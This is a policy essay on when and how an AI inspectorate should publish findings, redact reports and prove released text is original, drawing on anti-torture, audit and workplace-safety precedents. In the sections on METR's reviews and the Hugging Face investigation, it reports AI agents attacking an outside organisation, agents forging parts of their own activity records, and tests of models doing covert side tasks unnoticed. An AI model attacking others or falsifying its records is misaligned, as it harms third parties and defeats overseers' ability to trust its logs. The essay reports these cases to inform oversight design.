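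The Netherlands published its figures anyway, and outsiders soon found gaps in them. Leitmotiv, a Dutch research group that wants a moratorium on large data centres, counted 104 reports, though it thinks about 160 sites had to file one. The reported electricity use came to just under one terawatt-hour, a fifth of the national statistics office's figure. Of the 27 reporting sites that left out their electricity use, 24 ultimately belonged to American companies.

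These gaps might prove the Commission right if operators held back because the Dutch were going to publish, but nobody has compared reporting rates in a way that would settle it. Reporting is compulsory, though, and Schmidt found very few cases of enforcement anywhere in Europe. If operators ignore a legal duty because they face no consequences, secrecy is a poor remedy. Publication also allowed people to discover that the Dutch reports were incomplete.

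### A public statement as the last resort

The CPT needs a state's consent to publish a report, but it can say publicly without consent that the state won't cooperate. Article 10(2) of the Convention, quoted in the CPT's *Public statements*, allows a public statement when a state "fails to co-operate or refuses to improve the situation". The committee must first let the state make its views known. It can then issue the statement if two thirds of its members vote for it, which means 28 of the 42 members in office at the end of 2025. Members sit as independent experts, not as government delegates.

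Turkey was the first state that the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) criticised in a public statement. The Turkish government sent its views on 16 November 1992, and the CPT considered them in mid-December together with what a delegation had just found in the country. It then announced that torture by the police remained widespread. The committee has always treated public statements as a last resort and prefers talks with ministers. It has issued twelve statements, about one for every 45 reports.

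| State | Statements | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1992, 1996 | Most of the legal safeguards against torture were in place by 2003 |
| Russia | 2001, 2003, 2007, 2019, 2024 | Visits continued until 2021; Russia announced its withdrawal from the Convention in October 2025 |
| Greece | 2011 | Overcrowding and understaffing in prisons were still systemic in 2025 |
| Bulgaria | 2015, 2021 | Visits and talks continue |
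| Belgium | 2017 | A 2019 law dealt with staffing during prison strikes, the subject of the statement |
| Azerbaijan | 2024 | A full visit took place in September and October 2025 |

Azerbaijan provides the best evidence that a public statement can restore access. The Council of Europe said the July 2024 statement was made because of Azerbaijan's "outright refusal" to cooperate. Fourteen months later, a delegation spent 12 days in the country and visited 15 places, including the State Security Service's detention centre in Baku.

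In November 2024, the CPT's *Public statement concerning the Russian Federation* (2024) cited Russia's "ongoing failure to cooperate". Within a year, Russia had given notice that it was leaving the convention that requires it to admit the committee. The statement can't have ended the visits, since the last one was in 2021, and Russia had already lost its membership of the Council of Europe in 2022. Still, Russia no longer has any legal duty to let the committee in, and the CPT says no independent outside body now monitors the country's prisons.

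When a statement concerned bad conditions rather than refused access, improvement came slowly, if at all. In the early 2000s, a decade after its first statement on Turkey, the CPT reported that the country had most of the necessary laws and now had to apply them. By then Turkey had another strong reason to reform, because it wanted to join the European Union. Bulgaria received a second statement six years after its first.

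Six states are too few to establish much, and there's no comparison group of similar states about which the committee made no statement. The one systematic study here covers visits rather than statements. Meehan, a doctoral student at the State University of New York at Albany, converted the committee's visit reports into data and concluded that the Convention and the visits had improved human rights in places of imprisonment. That is encouraging for inspection in general, but the data are the inspectors' own descriptions and presumably exclude any state that withholds its reports.

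A statement also needs an audience that will act on it. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has promised to react "appropriately" to the committee's statements, which commits it to very little.

### Twelve months to fix the problem in private

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator that won access to Chinese firms in 2022, uses the threat of publication to press firms it can already inspect. In each inspection report, the part on the firm's quality control, meaning how it supervises and checks its own work, is private at first. By law, as the PCAOB explains, criticisms in that part become public unless the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. According to the PCAOB's *Remediation*, a firm can get comments on a draft of its response, and the staff then make a recommendation to the board on each criticism.

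This differs from the anti-torture committee's power in a way that matters for AI, because nobody has to decide that the case is grave enough for an exceptional step. The firm's deadline runs from the date the report is issued, and publication follows automatically unless the board judges the firm's fix good enough.

The board uses the rule regularly. It released withheld criticisms from one report in March 2026 and from two more on 1 September. It has also applied the rule to the largest firms. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* reports that both firms had failed to fix problems for the fourth time in a row. Ho's *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row* reports that Ernst & Young had failed three times in a row.

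The published cases can't show whether the threat of publication works, because the rule keeps criticisms secret when firms fix the problems. If the board publishes its criticisms of 20 firms, it may have criticised 25 firms, of which five fixed their problems, or 200, of which 180 did. An outsider sees the same 20 names either way. The firms that failed repeatedly may also have had different problems each time. An AI inspectorate that copied the rule should publish the total number of criticisms each year, without names, so that people could judge whether the threat was working.

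The repeated failures suggest that big firms can live with the embarrassment. A multinational company looking for an auditor has few firms to choose from, and a business that wants a leading AI model doesn't have many more. Delay weakens the penalty further. The criticisms of Ernst & Young came from inspections in the 2020 cycle but weren't published until March 2025. By then, readers couldn't tell from them how the firm was doing, and the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* warns that publication doesn't show anything about what a firm did after the 12 months.

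A year's grace is reasonable for retraining auditors, but it would be far too long for the invented data centre, whose chips could complete twelve training runs of the size the operator must declare in that time. Keeping an AI finding private for a period makes sense when it describes a security weakness that thieves could exploit. It makes little sense when the operator has refused to hand over logs, because the operator could hand them over the same afternoon.

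### What AI law and AI testers make public

European AI law leans towards confidentiality. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, national security and the conduct of investigations. This also binds the outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission.

The main commitment to publish is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the most capable models send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. They also agree to publish a summary, but only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce those risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. In practice, the developer makes the first decision about what is necessary. The Code better protects publication by outside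 evaluators, whose reports go to the AI Office with the developer's own, on terms meant to leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings.

California's law requires more disclosure about safety documents than about incidents. A large developer that removes anything from its published safety framework must describe the kind of material removed and explain why. The state may withhold incident reports from the public, and from January 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only a yearly summary that combines incidents and omits names.

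In Britain, the AI Security Institute decides what to publish, but no law guarantees it access to models to test. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart released detailed results of tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 instead described the progress of several dozen models in general terms. Because the institute needs every developer's goodwill, it has an obvious reason to prefer reporting trends to publishing results for named models.

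Article XIII of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let the treaty's technical body share detailed information with the public if its Director-General thinks this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI". The bar is low, because the Director-General need only think that publication *may* be necessary. But the clause permits publication without requiring it. The article is also about testing models, so a government could argue that the clause doesn't apply to a refused inspection.

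Other parts of the draft, however, restrict disclosure. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and tell the Executive Council only what is relevant to the agreement. Much of the evidence would come from national intelligence agencies, and the institute suggests adopting their rule that nobody passes on information without the supplier's permission. Under that rule, the Director-General might be convinced of a danger but have no right to reveal the proof.

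The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, and together they can dismiss its head. But a veto can't undo publication, so it is worth little if the Director-General may publish first and explain later. If the Council must have notice before publication, either country can stop the release. The draft doesn't settle which rule applies, and the clause's value depends entirely on that.

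The draft contains a clear duty to inform the public, but it applies only when a party uses force. It would be better if an equally clear duty also applied much earlier, when inspectors are first turned away. Otherwise the public might hear of a dispute only after a party has used force over it.

### Who should hold the decision

There are good reasons to let the inspected party read the text before publication and object to it. The inspected party has the best claim to decide what counts as a secret, because it knows which details in a log would help a rival or a thief, and inspectors may not. It will also show inspectors less if it expects its weaknesses to be made public. But if its objection is final, it can prevent publication, as happened with Russia's 23 unpublished reports.

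Inspectors know what occurred, and they don't need votes from the accused state's allies to publish. But they depend on access, which may make them as cautious in public as AISI's director was about Anthropic. They can also misjudge how much harm a disclosure would do. The anti-torture committee handles this sensibly. The visiting delegation doesn't decide alone, the state can give its views first, and publishing against the state's will requires the votes of two thirds of the members.

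The reason to involve governments in the decision to publish is that they have to deal with the consequences. Publishing evidence that a rival is close to a dangerous system could start a panic or a race, or give someone an excuse to attack. An inspectorate isn't equipped to weigh those risks, and voters can't remove it if it misjudges them. But a political body that must vote to release a report can suppress it by doing nothing. In a council of two that acts by consensus, the accused state would have to vote to release findings that embarrass it.

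The inspectorate could instead publish by default after a short fixed delay, unless the political body voted to postpone, with the accused state excluded from the vote. Each postponement would last for a set time and be announced publicly, so that people would know a report existed. On a council of two, the other member could still protect the accused state by voting for delay, but it would have to do so openly and vote again each time the postponement expired.

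The inspected party should also be able to publish its own account beside the report, as European governments do. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture complains that some governments answer a finding of ill-treatment by reciting the laws that forbid it. Publishing such answers is useful because readers can see how weak they are.

Even under a strict duty to publish, whoever decides what goes into the reports has a good deal of power. According to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, the law requires the board to make its inspection findings public but mostly lets it decide the form and content of the reports. An AI agreement should therefore require each report to state, at a minimum, which site or model the inspectors examined, what they asked for, what they received and what they concluded.

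### Why a refusal is easier to publish than a finding

Inspectors base a finding about a model or a data centre on the inspected party's information, and to explain it they may have to describe how the model works, who rents the chips or how a safeguard fails. But they can describe a refusal from their own files, which record what they asked for, when they asked and what came back. Confidentiality rules such as Article 78 mainly protect information that an authority obtains, and it obtains none when a request goes unanswered. For example, the Commission could have said in May 2026 whether it had requested access to Mythos without revealing anything about the model.

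The anti-torture committee's 2024 statement on Russia shows how little such a notice has to contain. The committee had asked about events including the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's death in prison, and had tried to arrange visits. According to the Council of Europe, Russia sent no information and did nothing to make visits possible. The committee treated that as a failure to cooperate. It could say so without disclosing any of the 23 confidential reports or claiming to know what was happening in the prisons.

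Russia's Foreign Ministry still called the charge untrue in its *Press release on the public statement of the European Committee* (2024), and complained that the statement left out Russia's lack of a representative on the committee. But an accusation of this kind is fairly easy to test, because a government can produce the answer it gave or let inspectors in, whereas a developer accused of building a dangerous model has no comparably simple way to respond.

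A notice needs more care when the obstruction involves people. The CPT has caught officials giving false information about where one detainee was. It has also found that staff warned some prisoners not to complain, or questioned them afterwards about what they had said. It threatens to use its public statements against such intimidation. If an AI company punished an engineer for talking to inspectors, a statement would have to report this without identifying the engineer.

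An inspection request can itself reveal sensitive information. A request based on satellite images, like the IAEA's to North Korea in 1993, can show the suspect what a foreign agency is able to see. It can also alert a cheat, who may move the evidence before inspectors arrive. In such cases the inspectorate should hold the notice back until the risk has passed.

None of that applies to the hypothetical operator, which knows what it withheld. After the five days for clarification, the inspectorate could announce that it asked for nine days of workload records, received six, and was offered no other way to check the remaining three. It should leave out the dates of the missing days because, if the military customer is real, an enemy could use them to work out when that customer was busy.

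## How a report is redacted, and how readers can check it

The notice about the missing logs needs only one cut, the dates of the three days. But a full inspection report may contain hundreds of statements about buildings, customers, software and people, and someone has to decide how to handle each one. Readers can't see what the editors removed, so they need a way to tell whether the cuts protect secrets or just spare someone embarrassment.

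### From the full report to the public version

Splitting the report into single statements first helps the editors, because one paragraph often mixes a harmless conclusion with a harmful detail. They then ask who could use each statement to do harm, and how.

| Kind of harm | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Security | An unrepaired flaw in the system that guards a model's weights | Delay until the operator has fixed it |
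| Trade secrets | The number of chips a company used to train a model | Give a range |
| Dangerous capabilities | The prompt that made a model explain how to grow a pathogen | Delete the prompt, but report that the safeguard failed |
| Inspection methods | The position of a hidden power sensor | Refer to "other evidence" |
| Personal data | The name of an engineer who spoke to inspectors | Delete |

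A statement that merely embarrasses the operator fits none of these rows, so it stays in.

Delaying publication is the mildest option, since readers eventually get the original words. It suits text that will only be harmful for a limited time, but the editors must name the date or event that ends the delay, or the text may never come out. Generalising makes a statement less precise while keeping its main point, for example by giving the month instead of the day. Deletion is for statements that would still be dangerous in vaguer words.

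Next, the inspected party comments on a draft. It should object to particular statements, explain the harm that publishing each one would do, and suggest other wording. The draft must already leave out the inspectors' sources and secret methods, so that an employer doesn't learn, for example, which engineer spoke to the inspectors.

This step needn't take long, even for a complicated report. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the researchers gave OpenAI a greatly expanded draft on 19 August, and OpenAI returned its comments and cuts the next night. After one more exchange, they published more than 80 pages on 26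 August.

Comments can also make a report more accurate. Earlier that month, OpenAI had repeated one of the investigators' calculations with a larger sample and confirmed that their records covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then gave them a much fuller set of records.

If the two sides can't agree on a cut, someone who works for neither should decide within a few days. The party that wants the cut should have to show that publishing the statement would cause harm, since it knows its own secrets best. Meanwhile, the rest of the report can be published on time, with a mark where the disputed statement would go, so that an operator's objection to one sentence doesn't delay the others.

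### Harmless details that reveal a secret together

Suppose a country has 200 large data centres, and the inspectorate wants to hide which one it visited. Its report mentions that the site uses river water for cooling, opened in the past year and has chips from two manufacturers. A quarter of the country's sites use river water, a tenth are that new, and a fifth mix manufacturers. If these features are unrelated, the number of sites that fit all three descriptions is about

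$$200 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 1.$$

Each detail alone would have left at least 20 candidates.

Readers can also work out a secret by combining reports. For example, one report might give a site's total as 100,000 chips, and another might mention a month later that 88,000 of them serve commercial customers. Anyone who reads both learns that 12,000 serve somebody else, even though each editor made a reasonable decision. The reason given for a redaction can also reveal secrets. If "removed for national security" appears only in reports on sites with military customers, a rival can use the label to find those sites.

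To guard against this, the inspectorate can keep a list of everything already public about each site and check each new draft against it. It can also give the draft, along with maps, satellite photographs and company accounts, to people who haven't read the full report, and ask them to work out what was removed. If they succeed, the draft needs more work.

An operator can use this argument against any sentence, because almost any fact could reveal something sensitive when combined with others. An operator that objects on these grounds should therefore have to identify those other facts and show what the combination would reveal. It can do this in private if the explanation is sensitive.

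### The data-centre report before and after

This example shows how the editors might treat the invented data centre, assuming its operator declared the number of chips to the inspectorate in confidence.

| | Full report | Public version | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On 3 March, inspectors at the Ridgeway data centre asked for workload records for 12–20 February. | In March, inspectors at the Ridgeway data centre asked for nine consecutive days of workload records. | Generalise the dates |
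| 2 | The operator supplied the records for 12–14 and 18–20 February and withheld those for 15–17 February. | The operator supplied six days of records and withheld three. [Dates held back: national security.] | Delay the dates until the customer's work is over |
| 3 | The operator said that the Defence Signals Agency had rented the whole site on those three days. | The operator said that the withheld records concerned a military customer. [Name removed: national security.] | Delete the name |
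| 4 | Inspectors offered to read the records on site, or to check traffic logs from the network room in Hall C. The operator refused both and suggested nothing else within five days. | Inspectors proposed two other ways to check the three days. The operator refused both and suggested nothing else within the five days allowed. [Location removed: site security.] | Generalise the offers |
| 5 | The site's 100,000 chips could have performed about $10^{25}$ operations in the three days. | In the three days, the site could have performed less than a fifth of the operations in a run that its operator would have to declare. | Give an upper limit |
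| 6 | A sensor on the second power line shows that the chips ran near full load on two of the three days. | Other evidence shows that the chips were in heavy use for part of the three days. [Source removed: inspection methods.] | Generalise the source |
| 7 | An engineer on the night shift said that a manager had told her not to discuss those days. | Inspectors do not disclose whether anyone at a site spoke to them in private. | Use the same sentence in every report |
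| 8 | We are certain that the operator withheld records it owed us. We cannot verify what the chips did, and we have no evidence of an undeclared training run. | Unchanged | Keep |

The fifth statement is easy to get wrong. The figure of $10^{25}$ operations looks like harmless arithmetic, but a reader can divide it by the number of seconds in three days and the usual speed of a chip:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{259{,}200 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 96{,}000 \text{ chips.}$$

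That is close to the number the operator gave in confidence. "About a tenth of a declared run" would reveal just as much, because the threshold is public. A reader given "less than a fifth" can work out only that the site has fewer than about 193,000 chips, but can still see that the gap is too small to hide a whole run.

The seventh statement can't have an ordinary redaction mark. A site may have only three engineers on the night shift, and the company would learn from a note about a deleted interview that one of them had talked. Putting the same sentence in every report, whether or not anyone spoke, avoids revealing this.

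Whatever else is redacted, the public version has to state what the inspectors requested, what the operator refused and how sure the inspectors are. If their confidence depends on evidence that readers can't see, the inspectors should say so. For example, the power sensor in the sixth statement gives them reason to think the chips were busy, but it can't show what job was running.

A public summary can mislead without any redaction if it leaves out how much the inspectors know, as English waste inspection shows. The Environment Agency reported for over a decade that at least 97% of waste sites were compliant. In May 2026 a watchdog, the Office for Environmental Protection, found that the agency could be confident about only 64%. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's summary of the findings, *The OEP rubbish Environment Agency’s claims* (2026), the agency had automatically put 29% of sites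 in the top band in 2022 without inspecting them that year. An AI inspectorate should list the sites it didn't visit separately from the sites it visited and found in order.

### A duty to mark and justify each cut

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows a developer of frontier models to redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The developer must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted text for five years. The rule covers the reports that accompany new models and the safety frameworks of the largest developers.

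The closed list of grounds usefully prevents a developer from cutting a passage merely because it looks bad. But the developer decides which cuts are necessary, and the clause gives no outsider a right to compare the redacted and unredacted versions. The developer also only has to describe a cut "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The night-shift engineer's case shows that some exception like this is unavoidable, but a company could interpret it very broadly.

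These rules are for documents that companies write about themselves. An inspectorate could adopt them and ask for more precision. For example, readers could learn how much is missing, what kind of material it was and when to ask again from a one-line note such as "[Two sentences removed: location of network equipment. Review in March 2028.]"

A duty to mark cuts also needs someone to enforce it. The Environment Agency keeps a public register of its monitoring, and when it leaves information out, it must state there that the information exists. Clyde & Co report that, according to the watchdog, the agency doesn't appear to do this. When the watchdog began its research, the inspection forms weren't available online or at the agency's offices. The agency has published new forms since August 2025, but anyone who wants an older one must ask for it.

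Readers can hardly complain about an unmarked redaction, since they don't know that anything was removed. A simple remedy is to number every statement in the full report and keep those numbers in the public version. If statement 43 follows statement 41, anyone can see that statement 42 is missing.

### A reader who has seen the full text

The public can't judge from redaction marks whether the cuts were fair, so someone independent has to read both the redacted and unredacted versions. METR has done this for Anthropic's *sabotage risk reports*, which assess whether one of the company's models, acting on its own, might help cause a later catastrophe.

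The first review covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of its report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its tests, and interviews with key employees. It also asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes four questions METR asked about the redactions: what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

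The cuts were small and concerned how Anthropic filtered data, trained models and ran its internal research, and how its models differed from one generation to the next. METR thought the cuts were justified. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could be confident that unmarked passages were complete.

METR did ask for one change. Anthropic had removed the evidence that its newer models weren't dramatically more capable than certain earlier ones, and METR recommended summarizing it because its conclusions depended partly on that evidence. The final version stated that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. The figures stayed secret, but readers could now see that part of the argument depended on them.

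Anthropic made five cuts to its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, each with a footnote. It attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of those four passages contained no intellectual property, but agreed that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth cut to "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR concluded that releasing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding. It thought that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one of them with little downside.

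These modest criticisms make the overall approval more believable, because a reviewer that notices a slightly wrong label has probably read the passage carefully.

A report can be incomplete even if its redactions are fair. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR didn't assess whether those answers belonged in the public report. In one important answer, Anthropic told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score indicated. That made METR slightly less worried about the score and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. METR published this exchange, so readers learned of a problem they couldn't have found by examining the redactions.

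In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on whether AI could automate research and development. This report had no redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had written that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects this claim, noting that five employees had at first given other answers and that one of the five never directly answered the question, even when Anthropic followed up. METR expected Anthropic to revise the sentence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it.

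A cleared reader should therefore check both what the summary claims and what it leaves out. An inspectorate could include both checks in the reader's instructions, along with a right to see the notes and data behind the full report.

METR reviewed Anthropic's research report under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. When a company has a veto, outsiders see only the reviews it allows, so a series of favourable reviews would be weaker evidence than it seemed. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would probably have been noticeable.

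The other weakness is that the company decides when to invite a reader. Anthropic changed its safety policy in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that the Trust hadn't used this power for the August report and urged it to do so next time. For AI inspections, the review should happen every time, and someone other than the inspected party should choose the reader.

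### What the Hugging Face investigators saw and left out

The investigation at OpenAI was a harder test, because the outsiders had to establish what happened instead of checking a finished report. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They received over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts recording what each agent did and how it reasoned. That was too much to read in the time, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They read many of the messages and selected parts of the transcripts themselves. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted.

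Their report shows why readers need to know how much access investigators had. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and had about 285 by the second visit. They picked 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that wrote them, but could find only three. On the third visit, with the fuller set, they sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They learned only then that some agents had successfully forged parts of their own records. A report published after the second visit would have missed this, even if it had been honest and well argued.

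OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, it could remove anything that wasn't already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets to distinguish them from the agents' own words. In several places they replaced a detail with a vaguer one, writing "[big]" for part of an agent's name. A name seems trivial, so OpenAI was presumably worried about what a competitor could infer from it. Elsewhere they noted that OpenAI had cut figures or methods to protect its intellectual property.

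The report opens with a short statement that, apart from the cuts it notes, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful because the investigators could have refused to sign it if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important. But the statement covers only what was important to their conclusions, and the seven questions they had agreed to didn't include how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. That cut may not have affected the seven answers, but it could matter a great deal to a reader who wants to know why the agents behaved as they did.

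Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They admit that this pressure affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though the team used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits for its analysis. An inspectorate with a legal right of access would face less of this pressure, and it shouldn't let the inspected party make the final decision on redactions.

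Describing cuts by type takes little effort. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, wrote in a forum comment that the removed material consisted of details of a checklist OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. This list would have been more useful in the evaluation itself, where every reader would find it.

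### Proving that a released paragraph is original

Suppose the inspectorate releases a withheld paragraph three years later, and the operator claims that inspectors have rewritten it. California's five-year rule would preserve a copy, but whoever keeps the copy could alter it. Cryptography can settle this kind of dispute without revealing the paragraph in advance.

The method uses a *hash function*, such as the widely used SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Publishing a text's hash therefore commits its author to the exact wording without revealing the text.

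A hash alone doesn't protect a short statement. The second statement in the table names three consecutive days out of nine, so there are only seven possibilities. A reader who guessed the wording could hash all seven versions and see which one matched. The inspectorate prevents this by adding a *salt*, a long random string, to each statement before hashing it. If $p_i$ is a statement, $s_i$ its salt, $H$ the hash function and $\|$ means joining texts end to end, the hash is

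$$h_i = H(0 \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, p_i).$$

Every statement needs its own salt, because the inspectorate must reveal the salt when it releases the statement.

The inspectorate then combines the hashes in pairs:

$$h_{12} = H(1 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(1 \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4),$$

and so on. The 0 and 1 at the front stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a statement. With the eight statements in the table, this gives four hashes, then two ($h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$), then a single one called the *root*. The structure is known as a Merkle tree, after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. The inspectorate publishes the root on the day the inspectors sign the full report, in enough places that nobody can quietly replace it.

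To release the second statement later, the inspectorate publishes its original text and salt, along with $h_1$, $h_{34}$ and $h_{5678}$. A reader calculates $h_2$ from the text and salt, combines it with $h_1$ to get $h_{12}$, then combines that with $h_{34}$ and the result with $h_{5678}$. If the final hash matches the published root, the statement is original. The other seven statements stay hidden. For a report of 1,000 statements, the inspectorate would need to publish only ten hashes alongside the text and salt.

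On the day of publication, the inspectorate could prove only the eighth statement in the table, because only that one keeps its original wording. If the editors have generalised a statement, its public wording will never match the hash, so a cleared reader has to vouch for it until the original is released.

If the inspectorate publishes the root only after the operator has commented, nobody can later prove what the inspectors first wrote. It would be better to publish one root before the comments and another after them. The inspectorate could also cheat by writing two contradictory reports, publishing a root for each, and later opening whichever suited it. A public log that links each root to a numbered version of a numbered inspection would make this obvious.

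The root shows that nobody has changed the text since publication, but the text may have been wrong from the start. In the Hugging Face case, about 7% of the transcripts contained output that the agents had forged. If OpenAI had hashed each transcript as soon as the agent finished, the hashes of those transcripts would still have matched. A hash also cannot force an inspectorate to release anything, and an inspectorate that loses the salts can no longer prove that a paragraph is genuine.

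In the invented data centre example, the scheme would be most useful once the military customer's work was over. The inspectorate could then release the dates of the three missing days, and anyone could check that they matched the dates the inspectors wrote down in March.

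## What publication does to public confidence and to cooperation

Proving with hashes that a released paragraph is original can't make an operator open its logs or a sceptic trust the inspectors. How much an AI inspectorate should publish depends partly on the effects of publication, which researchers can study. Publicity might make inspected parties behave better, but it might also make governments less willing to share what they know, or fail to convince the public. The most useful research concerns workplace safety, nuclear weapons and an air crash, so applying it to AI requires some care.

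### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, can inspect only a tiny share of workplaces each year. In 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to measure how the publicity affected other employers.

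Johnson compared what inspectors later found at the neighbours of workplaces whose penalties fell just above or just below OSHA's cutoff for publicity. A neighbour was a workplace in the same sector within 5 kilometres, whose managers and staff were likely to see the news. He used penalties close to the cutoff because OSHA publicised only the worst employers, so comparing them with ordinary ones would be misleading. Whether a penalty comes to $39,000 or $41,000 is largely chance, and OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff, so employers couldn't try to stay below it.

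OSHA didn't follow its own rule strictly. In a draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) estimated that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Later inspections found 0.45 fewer violations at the neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff. Since only about a quarter of those workplaces got a press release because of the cutoff, the effect of a release itself is larger:

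$$\frac{0.45}{0.26} \approx 1.7 \text{ fewer violations.}$$

Neighbours of workplaces just below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so a press release reduced violations by about 73%. The published paper gives the same percentage.

Several checks support this result. Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve at any distance. When Johnson repeated the analysis with false cutoffs, the effect disappeared. Before 2009, crossing $40,000 made a difference only in the two regions that already used that cutoff.

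He also found 47% fewer inspections prompted by serious accidents among the neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff. This matters because a nervous employer could hide hazards from inspectors more easily than it could hide a death. But the estimate is implausibly large. If only a quarter of the workplaces just above the cutoff got a release because of it, each release would have had to prevent more accidents than normally happened. Accidents probably fell, but by an unknown amount.

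The most quoted figure, which equates one press release with 210 inspections, is also the least certain. It comes from the published paper, and the draft's figure was at least 40. Johnson intended the lower figure to be cautious, since it left out workplaces that inspectors never visited and those more than 5 kilometres away. Such comparisons depend heavily on which workplaces the researcher counts, so the 73% is a better guide.

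Publicity has changed behaviour elsewhere too. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?* examines an Ohio programme that required facilities to post signs where they discharged pollution into water. Violations fell by about a third and discharges by about 8%. The signs went up at every outfall, so publicity can have this effect even when it singles nobody out.

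### Why AI developers might react differently

Johnson found that OSHA's press releases led to large improvements in areas with strong unions and none where unions were weak. He concludes that employers feared their own staff would use the releases to make demands. At neighbouring workplaces, the violations named in a release did not fall more than other violations, as would be expected if the releases worked by teaching managers what inspectors were looking for.

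Engineers at leading AI companies have plenty of bargaining power because they are expensive and hard to replace. But workers learned from an OSHA release about dangers to themselves, whereas three missing days of logs don't put engineers in danger at work. Engineers would have to pressure their employer for the public's sake, perhaps lowering the value of their own shares in the company. Some would, but the OSHA results don't show how many.

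The effect of a release also depends on how many other companies it reaches. In the draft, Johnson estimated that a release did as much at each neighbouring workplace as two inspections. A typical group of neighbours had about 20 inspections, which is how he reached 40. With six leading AI developers, a release about one would reach five others, so the same reasoning gives only ten inspections. Those developers also already know that inspectors and journalists are watching them, while many of the employers near a publicised workplace may have been thinking about OSHA for the first time in years.

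OSHA's fines averaged about $4,600 per inspection, low enough for bad publicity to matter more. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy quotes Johnson as saying that company lawyers told OSHA's former director their clients feared a press release more than a fine. This account is third-hand but plausible. The school also mentions a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. An AI developer's customers may find it harder to switch, as the big audit firms' customers do.

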